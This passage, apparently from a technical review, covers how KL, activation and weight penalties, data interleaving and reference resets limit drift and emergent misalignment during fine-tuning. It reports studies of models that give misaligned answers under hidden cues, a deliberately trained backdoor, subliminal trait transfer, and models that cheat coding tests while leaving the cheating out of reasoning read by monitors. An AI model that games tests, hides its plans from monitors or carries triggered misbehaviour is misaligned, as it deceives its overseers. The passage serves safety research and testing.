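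$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{ref}} - z_k\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature k, and $K^+$ and $K^-$ are the features that rise and fall with misalignment.

The researchers chose the features using bad financial advice and then fine-tuned on six subjects. On average, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the narrow behaviour fell by 4% in relative terms. A KL penalty, a persona vector and inoculation prompting all gave worse trade-offs in the same experiments. Penalising random features did not help. The penalty coefficients ranged from the thousands to 100,000, which is another reason to suspect that LDIFS was too weak, although the scales differ.

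The protection faded when training continued for more epochs, even with strong penalties. Restoring the original activations at the penalized layer removed the misalignment, so the model had probably learned to use other directions at or before that layer. One would expect this if the training data keeps favouring the general solution. A KL penalty on outputs avoids this problem on its anchor inputs because it penalizes output changes whichever internal features produce them.

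### The dispute over interleaving

Interleaving has produced very different results. Kaczér and colleagues removed most of the general misalignment by adding 5% good examples, while Soligo and Turner still found general misalignment when five-sixths of the data was good. The kind of example may explain part of the difference. Azarbal and colleagues found that a more varied safety dataset worked better than their first, which had only 221 distinct examples.

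The threshold for misalignment may matter too. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. Azarbal and colleagues set the threshold at 80 because the original model never scored lower. If interleaving raised an answer's score from 20 to 50, the answer would no longer count as misaligned under the first threshold but still would under the second.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to investigate the disagreement. It found that no single property of the interleaved data explained the gap, and that much of it came from the length of the evaluation prompts. The standard questions are very short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in both models. The study also found a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of interleaved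 examples will work. Rewriting benign examples to fall in this region substantially reduced misalignment.

Results from Mai and Kaczér suggest that the effect of longer prompts depends on the subject the model was fine-tuned on. They added a sentence about something everyday, such as sorting recipe cards, before the standard questions. After training with interleaved examples, the medical model gave misaligned answers 11.7% of the time with the sentence and 5.6% without it. For the legal and security models, the rate was slightly lower with the sentence. The version without the sentence also included other question formats, so length may not be the only cause.

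Differences in answer length can also make a repair look more effective than it is. Wang et al. report that training a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restores its good behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly rapid recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Developers who plan to repair a model after fine-tuning should therefore match answer lengths before trusting the result.

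### Choosing and checking a safeguard

A developer can start without an anchor, using a low learning rate and saving checkpoints often. Testing each checkpoint on the new task and on general behavior will show whether stopping early is enough. If it is not, the developer can use the results as a baseline that any anchor should improve on.

If the developer wants the new behaviour but needs to protect conduct elsewhere, the best-supported option is a KL penalty on requests separate from the fine-tuning data. Some of these requests should closely resemble the task but concern other subjects, as in Soligo and Turner's parallel examples. Others should cover the specific conduct to preserve, such as correcting a user's mistake. Several hundred varied requests are a reasonable start. The reference model can write the answers, and the developer should add some bad ones so that the penalty also covers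 answers that have begun to go wrong.

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data cannot write parallel examples for every task. Interleaving selected examples suits such a company better, because the method requires no knowledge of the customer's subject and did little harm to ordinary learning. In these experiments, a 5% share of interleaved examples was enough for the smaller model, but the larger one needed about 20%.

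The developer needs to tune the penalty coefficient β separately for each setup, because β = 0.1 completely blocked one harmless task but did not visibly impair another. To test a chosen value, the developer can multiply the learned weight changes by 1.5 or 2 and repeat the general questions. If misaligned answers appear, the penalty is too weak. The developer should also keep the penalty on until the end of training and use it again in any later fine-tuning on similar data.

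The final tests should use several training seeds and both short and long prompts. They should count incoherent answers separately, because a rambling model can appear less misaligned. They should also include general questions phrased like the fine-tuning data, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment can persist after interleaving and appear only on such questions.

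## Behaviour that output anchoring leaves unprotected

A KL penalty limits the model's average divergence from the pretrained model, taken over the model's answers and the prompts the developer chose. Rare answers and rare prompts barely affect this average, and internal changes that leave the outputs unchanged do not affect it. KL can therefore stay low while the model changes in ways that matter, and each kind of change needs a different test.

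### Rare answers

Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful answer to a prompt once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The reverse KL is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.006 \text{ nats}$$

At β = 0.1 this lowers the objective by 0.0006, which a rise of 0.06 percentage points in the success rate would offset if the reward is pass/fail. But a service that receives the prompt a million times a day would go from about one harmful answer a day to about a thousand.

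Forward KL is even less sensitive to a new behaviour like this one. Here it is 0.001 nats, roughly the answer's new probability, and it would be the same if the reference had given the answer one time in a billion.

A developer who looks for such answers by sampling needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one that appears once in a thousand times. The standard test for emergent misalignment often uses 100 answers to each of eight questions. Even if none of those 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could be almost 0.4%.

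Writing out some harmful answers and comparing their log-probabilities under the original and further-trained models takes less compute. A single pass through each model would reveal a thousandfold rise in an answer's probability, which adds 6.9 to its log-probability. The test can miss harmful answers worded very differently from the written ones, so the set should vary in style and length.

### Rare prompts

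A complete change of behaviour on one prompt might raise the KL on that prompt to 10 nats, for instance if the trained model always gives an answer that the reference gave once in 22,000 times. If this happens on one anchor prompt in 10,000, the average KL rises by 0.001 nats. A developer who estimates the KL from 500 random prompts has a 5% chance of including an affected one.

In principle, a prompt's rarity does not weaken its penalty relative to its reward, because frequency scales both equally and the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts. If an update that ruins the output on a rare prompt also raises the reward by 0.001 on each of the others, then at β = 0.1 the gain is ten times the added penalty.

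A developer can check for this by recording the KL on every anchor prompt and reading the answers to the prompts with the highest values. The developer should also report a separate average for each important group of prompts, such as medical emergencies or requests for help with weapons. Even a group that makes up only one in ten thousand prompts in normal traffic can have several hundred prompts in a test set.

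### Behaviour tied to a cue

That check fails if the developer does not know which prompts trigger the change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good answers to ordinary requests. They asked the eight standard questions with no system prompt, then asked them again with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. That prompt is harmless but resembles the code in the training data.

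| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data hardly changed GPT-4o's misalignment under the Python-string prompt. Some misalignment appeared under that prompt even when 95% of the data was good.

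The subject of a question can also act as a cue. In another experiment, the models learned from recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When the fish dishes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip. Its TruthfulQA score did not drop.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in, but it did not remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations. With the Python-string prompt, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt. These rates come from three training runs with 800 answers each, so they represent roughly ten misaligned answers with the prompt and one without. Some misalignment probably remained, but the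 size of the difference is uncertain.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

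These experiments test data mixing and later training, not KL penalties, but the explanation Dubiński and colleagues propose should still apply to some KL penalties. They suggest that a model can fit bad data by changing its behaviour in general or only when certain cues are present, and that good examples without the cues mainly counteract the general change. A KL penalty computed on ordinary requests without the cues would have the same weakness, because misbehaviour that appears only with a cue does not raise the KL on those requests.

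The closest direct evidence comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave badly only when a trigger was present, which is called a backdoor. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, each with a trigger as its system message. Without a regulariser, the model often misbehaved without the trigger too. A regulariser that preserved the model's default persona confined the misbehaviour more closely to the trigger, and a score measuring this rose from an average of 19.9 to between 56.6 and 65.4. With the trigger present, the misalignment rate averaged about 62% either way, so the regulariser made the backdoor harder to find without weakening it.

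By design, the KL penalty in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* confined bad advice to medical questions. A developer who didn't know the medical data was bad would have seen clean results on general questions.

The lesson applies less to a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data, because those examples contain the cue and the penalty therefore acts where the misbehaviour appears. Kaczér and colleagues found that such a penalty weakened both the narrow misbehaviour and the general kind. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the anchor inputs that interfere least with new learning also leave the most room for hidden misbehaviour.

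A developer can check for cues by asking general questions that reuse the system prompts, formats and subjects of the fine-tuning examples. The unmodified model should answer the same prompts, to show how much the format alone changes the scores. If the test finds a cue, adding similar prompts with reference answers to the anchor inputs would penalise the change in behaviour.

However, some cues are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. The trained model then gave misaligned answers even under innocent prompts, such as one asking it to be truth-seeking. Models trained on ordinary data, or not fine-tuned at all, did not.

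### Traits carried by innocuous data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from fine-tuning data that has no visible connection with it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt that made it misaligned and had it write number sequences. They removed the prompt and any visible traces of the trait, then fine-tuned the original Qwen model on up to 10,000 sequences. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 29.6% of general questions, compared with none before training.

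Their explanation starts from how much more likely each sequence is under the misaligned prompt than under a neutral one. For a sequence r, this gap is

$$G(r) = \ln P(r \mid \text{misaligned prompt}) - \ln P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The gap's average over the generated sequences is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the numbers. A single sequence may lean towards or away from the trait, but the set leans towards it. The effect accumulates during training. The correlation between a sequence's gap and the drift caused by a single update on it was only 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its total drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

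They also tried several KL coefficients and compared them with a penalty aimed at the trait alone:

| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, coefficient 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, coefficient 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, coefficient 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, coefficient 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Trait penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The strongest KL penalty removed most of the misalignment but lowered task accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. The trait penalty had almost no effect on accuracy.

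The formula for the gap may explain why the KL penalty did so badly. On number prompts, a student that copied the misaligned teacher exactly would differ from the original model by only about the average gap. Memorising thousands of arbitrary sequences moves the model much further from its original predictions, so it probably accounts for most of the KL on those prompts. A penalty strong enough to suppress the trait would then suppress the memorising first. Task accuracy here means reproducing the training sequences, so accuracy may fall less on a task where the reference model already gives good answers a fair probability.

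The trait penalty is a kind of output anchor. Before training, Liu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the model gave to a fixed set of answers under misaligned and neutral prompts, and used the difference to define a direction for the trait. During training, they penalised drift along that direction when it went outside a narrow band. The method requires the developer to know which trait to look for. They also list deliberate evasion and escape during longer training as unsolved problems. In some runs that tested a Llama model's preferences for particular animals, the penalty lowered task accuracy by about four points.

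A developer can reduce the risk by getting synthetic data from a different model family. When the researchers selected the sequences most likely to transfer the trait, a Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after training on Qwen data, 0.4% after Llama data and never after Gemma data. Other work has found that traits can transfer between families through records of agents' actions, so the safeguard is incomplete. The developer still has to test the student for dispositions unrelated to the task, even if the training data looks harmless.

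### Hidden changes that leave every output the same

A model's internal states can change while its outputs stay exactly the same on every input. A language model computes its next-token scores by multiplying a hidden state h, which is a list of numbers, by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A,

$$(W A^{-1})(A h) = W h$$

so replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ changes both but leaves every score unchanged. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that the same is possible at any hidden layer if the later layers compensate. In real models, steps that normalise the hidden state restrict which matrices work exactly, but they also make one change very easy. They divide out the overall size of the state, so doubling every number in it has no effect on the output.

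An output penalty cannot prevent changes that leave the outputs the same, since the KL is zero for all of them. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tried to make GPT-2 Small's hidden states harder to trace back to their prompts. Bell penalised the distances between the hidden states of different prompts and added a KL penalty to keep the outputs fixed. In one version, training lowered the distance penalty by shrinking all the distances to 83% of their original size, with their proportions almost unchanged. This gives no privacy, because an attacker can scale the states back up.

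Another version also failed, with some distances growing about sixfold. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3.5 in that run, or about 1.25 nats per token, so the model's outputs had clearly changed. The KL penalty was probably too weak to prevent this change, although Bell again attributes the failure to the penalty's inability to detect changes that leave outputs the same.

In an ordinary run, the new task's loss does not favour changes that leave all outputs the same. For them to occur, another term in the training objective has to favour them, such as Bell's distance penalty or weight decay. Models probably more often reorganise their computation in ways that only slightly affect outputs on the inputs the developer measures.

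Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for such reorganisation in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. They searched for the model's circuit, the parts of the network that determine its answer, but considered only attention heads, which make up the attention layers. They replaced each head's activity with what it produced on an altered question, then looked for a small set of heads whose replacement made the model give that question's answer.

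The base model's circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 attention heads. After two epochs, the circuit in the supervised model still contained 59.0% of those heads, compared with 72.5% in the model trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning model also forgot less, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues therefore suggest that preserved circuits may explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

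That explanation needs stronger evidence. The researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap is weak evidence about the circuits behind older abilities. They also describe starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the two methods had different starting points. The overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because a random half of the heads would include about half of the base circuit. Still, this one case shows that output KL and circuit overlap can rank two models in opposite orders.

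### When internal changes matter

Tests can only confirm that two models give the same outputs on the inputs tested, and models that rely on different circuits may behave differently on other inputs. If the outputs did match on every input, users could not tell the models apart, and a developer might not need to care about the internal differences unless someone planned to train the model further or monitor its internals.

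Further training can also expose differences between models that currently behave identically. For example, two models might each compute a score as the product of two weights. In one, both weights are 1, and in the other they are 10 and 0.1, so both scores are 1. A small step of gradient descent changes the score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. The same new example therefore moves the second model's score about 50 times as far. The Adam optimiser would reduce this difference but not remove it.

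The narrow medical model from the previous section is a practical example, since it became generally misaligned once training continued without the KL penalty. A developer can test for this fragility by giving the reference model and the anchored model the same short fine-tuning run and comparing how quickly each loses its refusals. The training data should resemble what later users or teams are likely to fine-tune on.

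Internal changes also affect monitors that read a model's activations. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an internal signal exceeds 2, and harmful requests usually produce a signal of 3. If training halves the signal and later layers compensate, the model behaves as before, but harmful requests now usually produce a signal of 1.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm. The developer should run the monitor on labelled examples with the new model before release, and refit it if its scores have shifted.

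Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can fail for a different reason. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used reinforcement learning to train models on coding problems whose tests they could cheat, for example by ending the program early with a success code. They compared runs with no KL penalty to runs with β = 0.02 on two Olmo models. The 7-billion-parameter model cheated about equally often in both runs, but its reasoning mentioned the cheating less often with the penalty. The model would work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheat.

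Golechha and colleagues do not claim that the penalty caused this, because they have only one pair of runs for each model, but it is plausible. A cheat can be a single line of code, while openly planning it in the reasoning may take many tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. The model can then reduce its KL by leaving the plan out of its reasoning and keeping the cheat. Anyone who relies on such a monitor should compare the reasoning with the model's actions at several values of β.

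### Penalising changes in the activations

A penalty on the distance between the new and old hidden states can detect changes that leave the outputs the same. It also helps an existing monitor stay accurate by keeping the internal signals on their original scale.

Distance between activations is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Picozzi shows that it depends on the coordinates a network uses, so outputs may stay the same despite a large distance or change greatly with a small one. An activation penalty can therefore block harmless reorganisation that the new task needs. The right coefficient also varies between models and layers, which makes it easy to set too low, as probably happened with LDIFS. Bell also added an activation penalty, but it contributed only about 0.01 to a loss of about 3, and the hidden states shrank to 44% of their original size. Bell thinks a weight about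 10,000 times larger might work.

Picozzi's alternative measures a change in the activations by its effect on the next-token probabilities. For small changes, this predicts the resulting KL divergence accurately, with a median ratio of measured to predicted values of 1.000 over 99 tests. It is a better way to limit side effects on behaviour, but it gives no weight to internal changes that do not affect the outputs, so it would not protect a monitor that reads the activations.

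Penalising only selected features allows more learning, but the model can produce the same behaviour through other features, as seems to have happened with BLOCK-EM during longer training. If the main aim is to keep a monitor working, it may be simpler to leave the activations unconstrained and refit the monitor after training, provided the developer still has labelled examples of what it should detect.

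## Keeping an anchor over many rounds of training

A developer who trains a model over many rounds has to choose which checkpoint to use as the reference. Keeping the original limits total drift, but the penalty then applies to everything the developer has deliberately taught the model since. If the first round taught a model Lithuanian, a KL penalty towards the original on Lithuanian prompts would pull it back towards poor Lithuanian in every later round. Using the latest checkpoint instead avoids this but removes the limit on total drift. Some newer methods use neither checkpoint and let the target adapt to the model's current answers.

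### How small steps add up

With a pass/fail reward, training to the optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference and trains again, the next round adds another 1/β. After n rounds,

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is where a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/n would have ended. At β = 1, a success rate of 20% rises to 40%, 65%, 83%, 93% and then 97% over five rounds. With a fixed reference it would stay at 40% however long training continued.

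Unwanted behaviour grows by the same rule. Suppose that on some prompts a faulty checker accepts one odd behaviour and rejects everything else the model does, and that the original model behaves this way once in 100,000 answers. A fixed reference at β = 1 would hold the rate below about one in 37,000. With a reference that moves after every round, it grows as follows:

| Round | Rate of the behaviour | KL from the previous round's model | KL from the original |
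|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.06 | 1.6 |

No single round looks alarming. The KL divergences of the ten rounds add up to only 0.10 nats, but the model ends 1.6 nats from where it began, so a developer cannot calculate the total drift by summing them. Five more rounds would bring the behaviour to 97%.

The example assumes that every round reaches its optimum, but real runs often stop well short of it. It also assumes that nothing else earns the reward. If the model sometimes answered these prompts correctly, the ratio of odd behaviour to correct answers would stay the same as in the original model. The danger is therefore greatest on prompts that the model cannot solve honestly.

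### Resetting the reference during a long run

The best-documented case of moving the reference is *Scaling Up RL* (2025), in which NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. NVIDIA kept a KL penalty while other projects were dropping theirs, arguing that those projects mostly started from base models, whereas its own starting model could already reason coherently and was worth staying near.

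As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. This is surprising at a coefficient of 0.0001, where a KL of 100 nats affects the loss only as much as one percentage point of success. The K3 estimator may be responsible. NVIDIA put it in the loss, where it pulls very hard on tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero in the trained model. If a token is 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the trained model, the pull is about as strong as a typical reward signal, even with this coefficient. A batch with millions of tokens will contain a few such tokens.

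To fix this, NVIDIA used hard resets, which replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and cleared the optimiser's stored averages. It split training into eight runs and reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When it extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, while a reset allowed scores to keep rising. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model had not followed.

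These results do not isolate the effect of the new reference, because every reset also cleared the optimiser and several coincided with other changes, such as more samples per prompt. The tests covered the same five kinds of task as the training, so they could not show whether the resets made the model worse at other kinds of task. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model must reason almost entirely in a new language. It reports a substantial drop in performance without the reset and the KL penalty, but it removed both at once, so either could be responsible.

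*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, is more cautious. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily and KL from the reference climbs without limit, while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It advises keeping the original reference, using a KL coefficient of at least 0.001 and stopping earlier. It considers refreshing the reference every 100 steps or so safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference, such as the method of Bai and colleagues.

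The two recommendations suit different aims. NVIDIA wanted the highest scores on the trained tasks, and the original model's habits eventually became an obstacle to that. A developer who uses the anchor to preserve those habits loses some of that protection with every reset.

### A target that adapts to each answer

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model to correct the answers of the model being trained. The frozen model receives the question and the answer and returns a corrected version with as few changes as possible. The model being trained then learns from this version alongside its usual reward. If the answer was already good, the frozen model copies it, and training on the copy constrains the model very little, however far it has moved from the original.

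In one example, the editor fixed an indexing error in a program, raising the program's reward from −0.3 to 1.0. The loss was near zero on the tokens before the correction and high on those after it. Because the editor sometimes makes answers worse, the method discards any correction that does not raise the reward. Late in training, the editor improved fewer than 10% of answers.

On conversation and coding tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary KL penalty made both drift and reward level off early. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the editor, drift and reward both kept rising. In a separate comparison on four coding tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO, and 33.0% after DAPO with the editor. Adding the editor lengthened training by 48%.

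The set-up somewhat favoured the new method. For the first comparison, Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with a KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty until training was stable. For the coding comparison, they list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, so this setting may have worsened the baseline's results.

The editor also protects much less than a KL penalty does. It keeps answers coherent and correct on the training task, but the coding tests do not show whether the model kept its other abilities. It also cannot remove a behaviour that the reward favours by mistake. If an answer gets full marks by cheating, no correction can earn a higher reward, so the filter would discard an honest rewrite. In the coding experiments, the editor was instructed to copy any answer with full marks unchanged.

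### Weight penalties that accumulate

The same choice arises in a different form with EWC, because each finished task adds something to protect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task or combining them, which is possible because a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. Separate penalties for a 7-billion-parameter model take about 42 GB of stored values per task, so ten tasks would need 420 GB. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes online EWC, which keeps one penalty centred on the latest weights and adds each task's Fisher information to a running sum.

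Storage then stays constant, but the penalty keeps growing. Take a single weight, and suppose that every task has a Fisher information of 1 for it and a different preferred value. With λ = 1, the loss on task t is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^{\text{new}}_t)^2 + \tfrac{t-1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{t-1})^2$$

and its minimum lies at

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,(\theta^{\text{new}}_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

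The second task moves the weight halfway to the best value for that task, the tenth moves it a tenth of the way, and the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way. The weight ends up at the average of the tasks' best values, which may not work well for any of them.

In *NORACL*, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) derive the same 1/t decline for a one-hidden-layer network learning random patterns with EWC. They also trained small networks on 50 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The number of weights still free to move fell steadily, and accuracy fell with it. To counter this, they add neurons when existing ones are both fully used and important to old tasks. The new neurons start with output weights of zero, so they change nothing at first, and the penalty does not cover them. The growing network did best but averaged only about 48% accuracy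 after 50 tasks. Raghunathan and colleagues expect larger networks to run out of free weights later, so the decline may be slow in a language model.

Online EWC can also weaken old penalties by multiplying the running sum by a factor γ before each addition. At γ = 0.9, the sum in the example levels off at 10, and every later task can move the weight about 9% of the way. The model can therefore keep learning, but a task from 20 rounds ago keeps only 12% of its original protection. The developer has to choose between a model that gradually forgets old tasks and one that learns less from each new task.

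### A hundred tasks in a row

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long anchored memories last in a language model. The model learned 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without access to earlier sets. The three datasets contained random symbol pairs, made-up facts, and real questions that the model could not answer beforehand.

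They combined three anchors, all tied to the model from the previous round. Before each new set, that model generated 300 texts for replay. A KL-style penalty on the new questions kept the outputs close to the earlier model's predictions, and a weight penalty used synaptic intelligence or online EWC. They also compared one LoRA adapter shared by all tasks with "merged" LoRA, which folds each task's changes into the main weights and starts a fresh adapter for the next.

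At the end of training, the model with no anchor could answer an average of 1.2% of all the questions. The best single method on each dataset averaged 8.1%, and all three anchors combined with merged LoRA reached 34.9%. Replay and merged LoRA contributed most, and using them together improved the score by far more than the sum of their separate gains. The model learned each new set almost perfectly under these methods, so the scores differed because of how much it forgot.

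Zhang and colleagues also measured a half-life, the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a set falls by half. It was one or two tasks with no anchor and 19 to 32 with the full combination. If the rate of decline is steady, a half-life of 32 means losing about 2% of the remaining accuracy with each task, which an ordinary before-and-after test would probably miss.

Every method still caused severe losses in mathematics and general knowledge. This is consistent with the design, because the original model was no longer the reference after the first round and the replay texts were meant to represent the earlier question sets. The weight anchor had a further problem with merged LoRA, because its penalty applied the old adapter's importance values to a new adapter whose weights had different roles. On the random symbols, combining the weight anchor with merged LoRA did worse than their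 separate effects would predict.

### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation uses a copy of the model, updated during training, as both the teacher and the anchor. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the model given both the question and an expert's answer. The student is given only the question, generates its own answer, and is trained to match the teacher's predictions at each token. This training is on-policy, which tends to cause less drift, and it needs no reward.

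The method depends on a teacher that answers correctly but stays close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples alone and all of them after seeing a demonstration. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, was 0.68 nats from the original, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When one model learned tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation improved each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to lose each skill once training moved to the next.

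Choosing the teacher's weights raises the same question as choosing the reference. A frozen teacher kept training stable but limited how much the student learned, while using the student's current weights made training diverge. Shenfeld and colleagues settled on a moving average of the student's weights. The method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and at 3 billion parameters it did worse than fine-tuning because the model learned too little from demonstrations in its prompt. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from teachers that were given a text.

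*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with a related method called SDPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) had introduced SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback such as an error message or one of the model's own successful attempts. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

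Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its scores had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and 9.9% on tool use, where the model had scored 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, scores collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

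They explain the drift by comparing the student with the model closest to the original that has the same success rate. This closest model only reweights the original's answers towards correct ones. A teacher that is given a particular solution also gives more weight to that solution's approach and format, even when other answers are equally correct. They prove that copying such a teacher moves the student at least as far from the original as the closest model is, and usually further. Training on the model's own answers therefore does not guarantee low drift if the target for each token comes from elsewhere.

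The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues did not test the demonstration-based method, and the method they did test differs from it in the teacher's input and in how the loss measures distance. The disagreement is still a reason to test self-distillation on a sequence of tasks before relying on it.

Updating a teacher in occasional jumps seems safer than letting it follow every fluctuation in the student, and the same may hold for other reference models. Moving the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each step replaces about 40% of it over ten steps. When Wang and colleagues instead made that 40% change all at once every ten steps, average accuracy after mathematics training rose from 65.3% to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 72.9%, slightly better than never moving it. They tested this on only one task.

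### Managing drift across rounds

The developer should keep the original checkpoint permanently, along with its prompt template, sampling settings and test scores. The checkpoint costs little to store, and nobody can measure total drift without it. After every round, the developer should compare the new model with both the original and the previous checkpoint, using the same prompts and the same direction of KL. The comparison with the previous checkpoint shows which round caused a problem. Only the comparison with the original reveals a slow decline, because KL resets to zero whenever a newer checkpoint replaces the reference.

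*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses the initial model as the reference in every round and applies the KL penalty only to tokens for which the reward gives no signal, so the penalty rarely opposes new learning directly. It also trains on the initial model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round. Every ten steps, it measures forward KL from the initial model on 170 separate examples. The researchers compared these measurements with their threshold of 0.01 only after training, but a developer could use the same measurements to stop a run.

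Before the first round, the developer should set a total drift budget for each group of prompts. Prompts that test refusals need a budget small enough for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful guarantee, such as 0.02 nats on each prompt. Prompts for a skill that the developer wants to change can have a much larger budget. If the developer plans to refresh the reference ten times, β must be ten times as large in each round to allow the same total change as a single run.

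A developer can also penalise KL from both the original and the latest checkpoint, with coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. For a pass/fail reward, the log-odds of success then rise by at most $1/(\beta_0 + \beta_1)$ in the first round and by at most $1/\beta_0$ over any number of rounds. With $\beta_0$ = 0.2 and $\beta_1$ = 0.8, the success rate in the earlier example still climbs from 20% towards 97%, but the accidental behaviour stops at 0.15%. These results assume that training reaches the ideal optimum, and the method requires running a second reference model. Hübotter and colleagues used a similar idea to stabilise SDPO, mixing the current teacher with the initial one.

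Anchoring to the original model cannot preserve skills learned later. To preserve those, the developer can save the checkpoint from the end of each skill's training and use it as the reference on that skill's prompts, as GLM-5's developers did in their final repair stage. Each checkpoint should pass the full set of tests against the original before it becomes a reference, because anchoring to it will also preserve its faults.

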